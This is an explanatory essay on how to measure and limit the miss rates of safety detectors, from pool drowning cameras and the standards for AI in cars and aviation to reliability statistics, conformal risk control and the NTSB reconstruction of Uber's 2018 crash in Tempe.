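ISO's *Public swimming pools* (2017), the international standard for drowning-detection cameras, covers systems that detect a motionless body on the bottom of the pool. The alarm must sound within 15 seconds of the body coming to rest. The system must detect at least 80% of test cases under set lighting conditions, and it may average no more than five false alarms a day in each pool during normal use. The supplier must run these tests in the pool itself before the system goes live, and the standard provides for daily and half-yearly tests after that. In the shallow-water test, a swimmer stands still for 35 to 40 seconds at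 each of five positions, to check that the system doesn't mistake a standing person for a drowned one.

An 80% pass mark permits a miss rate of one in five, twice the upper limit for integrity level 1. At the hypothetical pool above, that rate would mean an unnoticed drowning every 50 years instead of every 1,000. This is consistent with the standard's position that cameras supplement lifeguards and don't justify employing fewer of them unless a robust risk assessment shows that a pool can do so safely. A pool that cut its staff because it had a certified system would be assuming more reliability than the certificate supports. ISO reviewed the standard in 2023 and left it in force.

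A draft of a companion standard, ISO's *Public Swimming Pools* (2026), covers systems that react earlier, while a swimmer is struggling, sinking or floating face down. Testers divide the pool into 4-by-4-metre squares and stage one incident in each, using a trained person or a mannequin. To simulate a struggle, the person goes under at least three times within 45 seconds and spends 20 of those seconds under water. The system passes if it detects 80% of all incidents and 60% of each kind, so it can miss two struggling swimmers in five and still pass. It is also allowed up to 15 false notifications a day. The draft suggests repeating the tests at intervals, for example every six months.

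A 25-metre pool might have about 20 such squares. With so few tests, a system that really misses 30% of incidents would reach the overall pass mark about one time in four.

Airports apply the same idea to their security staff. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then tells the screener it was a test. Supervisors can therefore measure the miss rate during ordinary work, which they could never do with real bombs because almost no bags contain one. But the software adds the picture after the scanner has produced its image, so the test measures only the screener's misses. It can't reveal that a worn scanner is producing images too poor to show a real bomb.

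Where testers introduce the signal matters in industry too. Hauge and colleagues describe gas detectors that technicians test by feeding gas through a special port. The detector passes even if dirt has blocked the main openings, where gas from a real leak would have to enter. Sinking a dummy is better in this respect because it tests everything from the water to the pager.

The staged event also has to resemble a real one, and nobody can be sure that a lifeguard acting out a struggle looks like a panicking child in a crowded pool. If staff sink the same dummy in the same corner every morning, they mainly learn whether the camera, computer and pagers still work, which is useful for finding a camera that has been knocked out of position. To test the detector itself, they have to vary the dummy's location and appearance, the light and the number of swimmers. ISO says that camera systems have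 regularly helped lifeguards notice swimmers they had overlooked, but it gives no figures, and these can't be worked out from the pass marks for staged tests.

Even a crude test can find a large gap in coverage. Someone walking around the Antioch cafeteria with a replica pistol would probably have found the area the software did not cover.

### The safety case and the limits of use

Engineers collect the analysis and test results in a safety case, a written argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It begins with a main claim, which for the hypothetical pool might be that a lifeguard reaches at least 99 of every 100 unnoticed swimmers in time. Smaller claims support it, such as that the cameras cover the whole pool floor and that pagers work everywhere on the deck. Each needs evidence, such as a map of the cameras' views or a record of drills. A critic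 can then challenge a particular claim. If the only evidence for the detector is a pass under the 2017 pool standard, the case fails, because an 80% pass mark can't support a claim of 99%.

The argument holds only in the conditions it describes. ISO requires the supplier of a pool system to study the site before installation and state the minimum lighting. The supplier must also provide a drawing of the areas the cameras cover and those they don't. This study becomes part of the contract, so the buyer and the supplier agree on the intended coverage before anything goes wrong.

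In aviation and road transport, engineers call the stated conditions the operational design domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) cites a European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) definition that includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. Position, speed and weather are fairly easy to check in use. Specifying what an image may look like is much harder, and Dario and colleagues observe that engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot write a full specification. Keeping to the stated limits is necessary for the safety case, but it doesn't guarantee a low miss rate, because a detector may also fail on an input well inside them.

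The operator also has to notice when conditions have changed. The direct way would be to count the detector's misses, but that requires knowing the correct answers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, notes that these are often unavailable while a system is running. Operators commonly look for changes in the incoming data instead. A change in the data is a reason to test the detector again, but it doesn't show how many events the detector is missing.

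### Standards and legal duties

Several newer documents extend these methods to learned components and mostly leave it to the developer to propose and defend a permitted miss rate.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm caused by road vehicles when nothing has broken. A camera that can't pick out a pedestrian against low sun is a typical case. Developers have to search for the conditions that trigger such failures, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists what it should cover, but sets no minimum for detection performance. AMLAS, from the University of York, is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. A team starts from a system-level requirement, such as not hitting pedestrians, and translates it into measurable requirements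 on the detector. The team then collects evidence about the training data, the trained model and its behaviour once installed.

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, deals with AI in cars. It covers random hardware errors, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies", such as when a detector works as designed but misses a cyclist. ISO describes it as a framework for the whole life of a system, from deriving safety requirements to assembling evidence for an assurance argument. It is a publicly available specification, which is less settled than a full international standard, and in February 2026 ISO marked it for revision. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered a project for the first part of a full standard, *Road Vehicles* (2026), which will define the terms and concepts for a series. Carmakers will probably have to work with the 2024 text for some time.

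Aviation rules are also unfinished. EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a proposed third issue of its guidance in June 2026. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to each area of aviation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants questions such as whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and how the operator will discover worsening performance after installation. These questions apply to misses but don't mention them specifically. EASA also wants the amount of evidence to depend on how much people rely on the output. A tool may not need separate approval if someone independently checks everything it produces. This exemption could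 be risky for a detector, because a person who checks only its alarms won't see the signals it missed.

In the European Union, some of these expectations are becoming legal duties. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions, but it doesn't specify an appropriate miss rate. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Aircraft are covered separately, through aviation law, and EASA wrote its November 2025 proposal in response to the Act's requirements.

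### Does a careful process produce few misses?

A manufacturer could follow every one of these documents and still sell a detector that misses too much, because a hazard analysis doesn't make a network better at recognising faded signs. Critics of process-based assurance can point to the rules for airborne software. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* explains that these rules deliberately avoid failure probabilities and instead have developers follow a more rigorous process where a failure would be more severe. This makes some sense for conventional software, because reviewers can trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, but nobody can point to the part of a neural network that handles faded signs. EASA itself accepts that engineers may be unable to specify a learned system's behaviour fully in this way.

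Defenders of the method can reply that measurement is part of the process. The aircraft example ends with a testable number, one unconfirmed sign in 5,000 taxi operations. Without the hazard analysis, the developers would have had no reason to choose that number and might have settled for a detector that worked on 90% of images. The process also addresses misses that the network doesn't cause. A coverage drawing and a check of every pager take little effort and prevent failures that no amount of training could fix.

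The reply works for everything around the detector, where a school or a pool can do most of the checking in a few days. The detector itself still needs a measured miss rate, however good the process, and lower rates are harder to establish. A few dozen staged incidents can give a fair idea of whether a pool system misses more than one swimmer in five. To support a miss rate of one in 5,000, the aircraft's developers would need many thousands of separate approaches to signs, in the mix of weather, light and faded paint that the aircraft will meet. If they retrained the network, they might have to start again.

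## The case that testing cannot rule out rare misses

Some reliability researchers doubt that anyone could supply the evidence a safety case needs. They accept that a hazard analysis can produce a permitted miss rate, such as one sign in 5,000, but they argue that when this rate is very low, no feasible test can show that a detector meets it. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, says the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". On this view, people should rely on a detector only as far as tests have shown that it works, even though it may well be better.

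### How many events a test needs

Suppose a detector misses each real event with probability $p$, and testers try it on $n$ events that are independent and representative of those it will meet in use. It catches them all with probability $(1-p)^n$. If testers see no misses, they can rule out any value of $p$ that would have made this result very unlikely, which by convention means a chance of less than 5%. The largest value they can't rule out is given by

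$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the rule of three, testers who see no misses in $n$ events can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about $3/n$. If a pool system catches all 20 staged incidents, they can therefore be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 15% of incidents.

| Miss rate to be shown | Real events needed, with no misses | One site with one event a month | 100 such sites |
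|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 30 | 2.5 years | 9 days |
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 years | 3 months |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 years | 2.5 years |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 years | 25 years |

Pooling sites saves a lot of time, but only if they all run the same version of the detector in similar conditions.

The table also assumes that the detector misses nothing during the test. With a single miss, the number of events required rises from 3,000 to about 4,700. Good detectors will often fail the zero-miss test. A detector with a true miss rate of one in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 events without a miss.

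The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, ran a safety monitor through 100 ordinary driving scenarios in a simulator and saw no false alarms. They calculated that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. (They used a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider than the one above.)

Testers can still find out that a detector is bad. They don't need thousands more cases to see that the sepsis model near Boston misses more than one in 1,000. Most of the detectors described so far miss often enough for an ordinary test to show it. The difficulty begins when a detector passes an ordinary test and someone wants to rely on it to miss far less often than that test can establish.

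### The impossibility arguments of 1993

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what anyone can conclude from software that has never failed. Suppose a program has run for a time $t_0$ without failure, in steady conditions, and we had no opinion about its reliability beforehand. They show that the chance of its running for a further time $t$ without failure is

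$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A monitoring system that has gone a year without a miss therefore has a 50% chance of going another year without one. For a 99% chance, it would need to have gone 99 years without a miss.

An observer who starts with a favourable opinion of a system can reach a stronger conclusion, but that conclusion then depends mostly on the opinion. In one example, engineers want a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand. They essentially have to believe that the system meets the million-hour target before they start testing.

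Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify such a belief. A developer's record gives only limited support. If all of a developer's previous $n$ products met their targets, and we knew nothing else, the chance that the next one will is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, there is still a one in 12 chance that the next product will miss its target. Finding and fixing faults helps, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In the test data for one command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

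A fix may also introduce a new fault. This is a particular worry with a learned detector, because retraining can change its answer on any input, including those it used to get right.

Butler and Finelli made a similar argument at NASA in the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate it would fail once every 10 billion hours on average, so testers would have to run one copy for about 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see a single failure.

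Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for a system that receives inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the 1.14 million years of testing would take 1.3 years. Many learned detectors fit this description. A hospital, for example, can run a sepsis model over ten years of stored records in far less than ten years. But testers must also decide whether each output was right, as Butler and Finelli point out. To show a miss rate below one in 1,000, the hospital would need records of about 3,000 patients known to have had sepsis. A large hospital group might have that many, but no school district has footage of 3,000 real shootings.

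According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at integrity level 4, but also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is more hopeful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

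### Capping the reliance

Littlewood and Strigini allowed for the use of software where lives depend on it, but they preferred to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be extremely reliable. Under British nuclear guidance at the time, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, whatever its developers claimed. Separate protections had to provide any further reliability the system needed.

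The same approach would work for a pool. If a camera system has caught all 60 of 60 realistic test incidents, the operator may assume that it misses no more than 5% and work out how many lifeguards the pool needs on that basis. The true miss rate might be as low as one swimmer in 10,000, but the operator would still plan for 5% because nobody has shown that the rate is lower.

This cap can be compatible with the comparative view. Littlewood and Strigini noted that human failure is already quite common in surgery, so a moderately dependable surgical robot would often reduce the risk. They were more sceptical about replacing part of an arrangement that is already safe enough. Their example was a new alarm system, whose effect on risk depends on how often it misses, how often it raises false alarms, and how well its operators are trained. Unless the new system behaves almost exactly like the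 old one, it is hard to tell whether the change is safe.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the argument after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found its basic message still valid. Although often cited for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, they denied having set one. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. But requirements had tightened faster than the means of checking them had improved. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B two decades earlier. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take 3 billion demands without a failure.

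### Miles without a death

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from Kalra and Paddock, who published it at the RAND Corporation in 2016. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars were no worse, the cars would have to cover

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single one. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, who use the RAND study as their benchmark, also give its figure for showing a rate 20% better than that of human drivers, which is about 5 billion miles.

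The 275 million miles seemed out of reach in 2016, but Waymo's large fleet had driven 271.3 million without a human driver by June 2026. The calculation also requires that no fatality occur in those miles and that the cars and conditions stay the same throughout, but Waymo's total comes from many software releases in several cities.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, explains why the change of software matters. Waymo cars had driven past stopped school buses while children were getting on or off, and Waymo's recall in December 2025 did not fully solve the problem. Koopman considers two explanations. The cars may have been doing this all along, in which case Waymo either didn't know or didn't correct it. Or the behaviour may have been new, in which case all the safe miles on earlier software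 had failed to predict it.

By his rough estimate, the cars committed this violation perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. It was unclear whether the cars failed to recognise the buses or recognised them and drove on. He worries that other serious hazards may remain undiscovered until the fleet reaches more cities, though he doesn't argue that the cars are more dangerous overall.

### Misses that never reach the record

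The arithmetic so far depends on somebody noticing every miss. In the field, this rarely happens, and the unnoticed misses usually make a detector look better than it is.

People investigate alarms, so they confirm most of the events that a detector catches but only some of those it misses. Suppose 100 events occur, the detector catches 80, and people later discover five of the 20 it missed. The record then shows five misses in 85 events, a miss rate of 6%, when the true rate is 20%. The nurse's drug thefts in Tennessee would not be in the record at all if his colleagues had not noticed his condition.

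A perfect record is also weaker evidence when some misses go undiscovered. If people discover a share $r$ of all misses and the miss rate is $p$, the chance of recording none in $n$ events is $(1-rp)^n$, and the upper bound on the miss rate becomes about $3/(rn)$. If they discover a quarter of misses, the number of events required rises from 3,000 to 12,000. If $r$ is unknown, a clean record gives no upper bound on the miss rate.

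The school bus incidents show how much the discovery rate can vary. Koopman says the reports came mainly from Austin because its buses carry cameras that automatically record passing vehicles. In Atlanta, reports depended on somebody happening to see the car. The number of reports from each city is therefore a poor measure of where the cars behaved better.

Other records contain the failures but not enough detail to count the misses. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine logs that show when a car's safety software made a mistake but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They imagine a log of 50,000 decisions with four mistakes, a failure rate of 0.008%, which looks excellent. But suppose only 20 of those decisions involved a real danger. The miss rate could then be anywhere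 from zero, if all four mistakes were false alarms, to 20%, if all four were misses.

Labels can be hard to supply even for someone who reviews every case. If a car brakes automatically and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe using a simulation to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking. Labelling mistakes can also make a detector look worse than it is. If an early sepsis alert leads to treatment that prevents the illness, the hospital may record a successful detection as a false alarm.

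Finally, many operators, such as hospitals that use drug-monitoring software, have no duty to report misses, so public estimates depend on who chooses to publish. If ten hospitals have 100 events each, and five of them miss five events each while the other five miss 35 each, the overall miss rate is 20%. If only the better hospitals publish, the rate appears to be 5%. A reporting duty would correct this bias but not the bias from undiscovered events, because companies can't report misses they never learn about. Even Tesla's data on crashes involving its own cars are incomplete.

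### Simulated events

When real events are scarce, testers can simulate them in large numbers. Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles of driving by 2020. If simulated events counted as much as real ones, 3,000 would be easy to produce.

Littlewood and Strigini agreed in 2011 that faster computers had made very long tests feasible. But they pointed out that testers then have to trust the simulator and the program that decides whether each answer was right.

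Testers also have to choose the right mix of events. Yang and Wang simulated a pedestrian detector in 100 ordinary scenarios and in 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. To pass, the detector had to report a nearby pedestrian with high confidence in at least 90% of video frames. It failed in 1 of the ordinary scenarios and 31 of the difficult ones, so its overall failure rate depends on how often real conditions are difficult. If they are difficult 1% of the time, the detector fails in 1.3% of cases, and if they are difficult 20% of the time, it fails in 7%. Running more simulations won't show how often real roads have difficult conditions.

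Conditions that nobody thought to simulate are a worse problem. Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating a doubtful assumption cautiously, by supposing that the system fails whenever the assumption is false. If a simulator covers 99% of the kinds of event that occur in practice, we would assume that the detector misses the other 1%. Even a perfect result in simulation could not support a claim that the miss rate is below one in 100.

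To support a miss rate of one in 1,000, the simulator would have to cover at least 999 of every 1,000 real events. By the rule of three, someone would have to compare about 3,000 real events with the simulator to establish this, so we seem to need as many real events as we would to test the detector directly. The one advantage is that the real events could come from any source, and the comparison would remain useful after the developers retrained the detector. They could collect the 3,000 events once instead of waiting for another 3,000 after every release.

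### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Another response is that engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics can combine what they already believe with the test result, but they normally have to assign a probability to every possible miss rate. Few people can do this honestly, and when misses are rare, arbitrary choices of these probabilities may determine the answer.

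Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues apply to automated cars, requires an assessor to state only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than some design target. Many sets of beliefs are consistent with that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable conclusion.

Let $\theta$ be the assessor's confidence that the miss rate is at or below the target $\varepsilon$, and let $p$ be the higher rate that the test is supposed to rule out. In the worst case, a good detector only just meets the target and a bad one is only just worse than $p$, because this makes them hardest to tell apart. After $n$ events without a miss, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than $p$ is at least

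$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Suppose the test has to show a miss rate below one in 1,000, and the assessor is already 90% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000. About 750 events without a miss, a quarter of the number the rule of three requires, would raise confidence in the one-in-1,000 claim to 95%. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence in the one-in-100,000 rate would need about 5,200.

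Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for cars. Their method requires 69 million miles without a fatality if the assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10% confident. The RAND method requires 275 million.

The method is sound, but its result depends on whether the initial confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety system that doesn't use machine learning and can stop the car when the learned software fails. Engineers can check such a system by conventional means. A pool camera or a sepsis model that works alone has no such backup, so the assessor would have to be very confident in the learned detector itself, and few assessors have good reason to be.

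Changing the software also adds to the testing required. Suppose the cars have completed the 69 million miles and the developers release a new version. If the assessor is 99% confident that it is no worse than the old one, Zhao and colleagues require another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, they require about 170 million, more than twice as many as the old version needed. The new version can need more miles because the strong initial belief was about the old one, and only part of that belief carries over.

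Salako and Muhammad found that an assessor who applies the method cautiously can still be too optimistic when the data lack labels showing whether a mistake was a miss or a false alarm. They consider software that has made about 900 billion correct decisions before its first mistake. If the assessor knows the type of mistake, the worst-case calculation may require about 10 trillion more correct decisions to restore 95% confidence. If the assessor ignores the type, the figure is roughly 1,000 times smaller. Knowing the type raises the requirement because a hopeful assessor might have believed that good software almost never makes that kind of mistake, and seeing one undermines that belief.

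They also relax the assumption that events are independent. Confidence then rises at first as correct decisions accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run without failure may mean either that the software is reliable or that conditions have stayed easy.

The method is still useful within these limits. Salako and Muhammad support starting with a few installations and expanding as evidence accumulates, which limits the harm if the initial confidence was wrong. This approach suits a taxi company better than a school, where there may be very few real demands even across a large group of installations.

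### Setting the threshold for a target miss rate

The methods above start with a finished detector and estimate its miss rate. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) instead starts with a target miss rate and sets the detector's threshold to meet it. The guarantee holds even if the detector is inaccurate and nobody understands how it works.

The developers collect $n$ real events that they did not use for training and calculate the detector's score for each. They then choose the highest threshold that satisfies

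$$\frac{\text{number of these events missed} + 1}{n+1} \le \text{target miss rate}.$$

*CARE* (2026), which applies the method to summaries of medical documents, states the rule in this form. With 999 events and a target of 1%, the number missed plus one can be at most 10, so the threshold may miss at most nine events. The developers would set the threshold just below the tenth-lowest score.

The extra one in the formula is for the next real event, which brings the list to 1,000. If that event resembles the others, its score is equally likely to fall at any position from lowest to highest. The detector will miss it only if its score is among the ten lowest, and the chance of that is 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

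Developers have to calculate the miss rate from real events only, because including non-events would make it look tiny. *CRC-Screen* (2026) does this for software that checks orders for synthetic DNA by calibrating the threshold on known hazards alone. Its guarantee therefore applies to the share of real hazards that the software misses.

This guarantee is useful but weaker than it sounds, because it holds only on average. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) makes clear that the average is over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn, as well as over new cases, so a detector calibrated on one particular set may exceed the limit. With 999 events and nine misses, there is nearly an even chance that the detector misses more than 1% of future events, and about one chance in 20 that it misses more than 1.6%. Developers who want to be 95% confident of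 staying below 1% can allow only four misses in the 999. The method leaves little margin even on average, since the expected miss rate in this example is normally at least 0.8%, according to a result cited in *ReCIRC* (2026).

The method also doesn't limit false alarms. If the tenth-lowest score among real events is lower than most healthy patients' scores, the detector will meet its 1% target by raising an alarm for most of those patients. To limit misses to one in 1,000, the method still needs at least 999 real events, and with only 999 the threshold must catch every one.

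The most important condition is that future events resemble those used for calibration. Formally, this is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new events together would not change their probabilities. A new camera, a different group of patients or a thief who has learned how the software works could each break this condition. Such distribution shift can raise the miss rate well above 1% even if the threshold stays the same. The calibration list may also be biased from the start, because it contains only events that somebody discovered.

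*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that change. The guarantee becomes looser as new events differ more from the old ones, and somebody has to estimate that difference. *CRC-Screen* estimates it by comparing scores from the old and new data, which it calls "a coarse but workable proxy". Even when the data do not change, the target applies to all events taken together, so if fog is rare, a detector can meet the target and still miss every event in fog.

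### Where the three views part

A supporter of the comparative view, a safety engineer and a sceptic about testing could agree on all of this arithmetic and still disagree about whether to install a particular detector. Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much harm to accept while waiting for better evidence, and the rest depends on five questions of fact.

- **Where between the sensor and the alarm do signals get lost?** If most misses come from poor coverage or undelivered alarms, inspections can prevent many of them without a test of 3,000 events.
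- **Why does a detector that passed its tests miss events in use?** Test results and calibrated thresholds are useful only if the future resembles the data behind them.
- **Can a system notice that it is missing something?** If it can, operators could fall back on other protection before anyone gets hurt.
- **Does a second detector catch what the first one misses?** If two detectors each miss one event in 100 and their misses are independent, together they miss only one in 10,000. Testers could check each detector's rate with about 300 events, but they would still have to justify the independence.
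- **Do people catch what the machine misses?** A cap on reliance protects people only if someone is able to deal with the remaining events.

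## Where between sensor and alarm a signal is lost

A monitoring system can miss an event because no sensor was pointing at it, because the learned detector failed to recognize it, or because a later step threw away the detector's result. People tend to blame the detector, and it may well be at fault, but preventing the next miss requires knowing which of these happened.

An event has to get through every link in the chain, so the chances multiply. Suppose a school's cameras cover 80% of the places where someone might draw a gun. They give a usable picture in 90% of those cases, the detector recognises the gun in 95% of the usable pictures, and the alarm reaches somebody in time in 90% of the cases that remain. The share of events that the system reports in time is then

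$$0.80 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \approx 0.62.$$

The system catches 62% of events, though the vendor could truthfully advertise a sensitivity of 95%. A perfect detector would raise the share caught to 65%, while full coverage would raise it to 77%.

### How each link fails

Coverage fails when no sensor can pick up the event. The room may have no camera, the camera may point the wrong way, or it may not be connected to the software. Records can have gaps in coverage too. Software that reads records from the medicine cabinets on a hospital's wards but not from those in its operating rooms can't detect a theft in an operating room.

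A sensor may also cover the event but supply data that the detector can't use, often because the event is too far away. If a camera's picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers a 90-degree view, a pistol 20 centimetres long spans about 38 pixels at 5 metres but fewer than 10 at 20 metres. Darkness, glare and dirt also degrade the image. According to Gizmodo's *School’s AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting*, Philadelphia's transit agency ended its contract with ZeroEyes, another gun-detection company, because the software failed to integrate with the agency's cameras. A government laboratory had earlier questioned whether ZeroEyes could work without high-quality images.

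A recognition failure occurs when the data are good but the detector still gives the event a low score. The sepsis model near Boston is probably an example. It was running and had the patients' records, but its score often did not rise in time to give advance warning.

A detector may also recognise an object only intermittently. Many systems wait for several detections before they raise an alarm, because a single one is often a mistake. Suppose a detector recognises a struggling swimmer in 80% of video frames, independently of the other frames. Only 33% of five-frame sequences will meet a rule that requires five detections in a row, while 94% will meet a rule that requires three out of five. Software that predicts movement also needs continuous recognition, because it compares an object's positions over time. If it loses track of which object is which, it has to start the comparison again.

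The alarm rule can then discard an event that the detector has recognised. Besides a threshold, the rule may include a minimum duration, a silent period after each alarm or a delay for checking. Designers add these filters to reduce false alarms, but each can also remove a real event.

Finally, the alarm has to reach someone who can act in time. In one Taiwanese pool system, the alarm is a light beside the pool, followed by a sound. The developer plans to add an app for lifeguards' watches, according to a news report, 聯合新聞網's *泳池導入AI防溺系統 體育局長：是另一雙眼、不能取代救生員*. Even a prompt alarm may come too late for some events. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told Musa that school shooters usually keep the weapon hidden until just before they use it. If an attacker fires five seconds after drawing a gun, even a flawless detector can't prevent the first shot, though it can bring the police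 sooner.

### Tempe, 2018

The clearest account of a signal passing through these links comes from a fatal crash. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety driver was looking down at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, used the car's logs to reconstruct what the software did.

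The car carried eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. None of them reported a fault. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the following sequence of events.

| Seconds before impact | Label given to the woman | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
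| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary after each switch, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
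| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible, and the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The safety driver takes the wheel |

The radar first detected the woman from about 107 metres away, so neither coverage nor sensing was the main problem. The trouble began with how the software predicted objects' movements. It combined an object's earlier positions with a goal that it assigned according to the object's label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to travel along that lane. The software assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary.

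Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. The woman moved roughly 9 metres across the road in those 5.6 seconds, and a continuous record of her positions would have shown that she was crossing. When a label did last for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, presumably because it had too few past positions to override the path it usually expected of a vehicle or bicycle.

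Labelling the woman a pedestrian might not have been enough. The software did not assign pedestrians a goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it kept labelling that person a pedestrian, and it never gave this woman that label. The NTSB attributes this failure to the lack of a crosswalk in one passage and to the general difficulty of identifying objects in another. Uber could have foreseen the situation. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and the operators' training included dummies that imitated such people.

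The alarm rule added a further failure. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, or until the driver took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. In Tempe hard braking could not prevent it, so the software did not brake hard, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

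The software also gave the driver no warning when the delay began. This seems a worse decision than delaying the brakes, because braking hard for no reason can cause a crash, while a needless alert is only a nuisance. Uber could have sounded the alert a second earlier without braking.

The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how much each failure mattered. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 47 metres from the woman's path and could have stopped in about 42 metres within its ordinary braking limits. At 1.2 seconds it had only about 22 metres left, and even if it had started to brake immediately within the same limits, it would have hit her at more than 30 miles per hour. Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved her. The failure to predict her path in the preceding seconds did more harm because it used up the time when ordinary braking would have worked.

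The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. The two sets of radars would have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, varying the woman's movement across 20 runs. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results assume perfect sensors, so they are probably optimistic. Volvo's system did better in the simulation because it acted on its detection, even though it did not identify her as a hazard until she was 50 metres away, less than half the distance at which Uber's radar first detected her.

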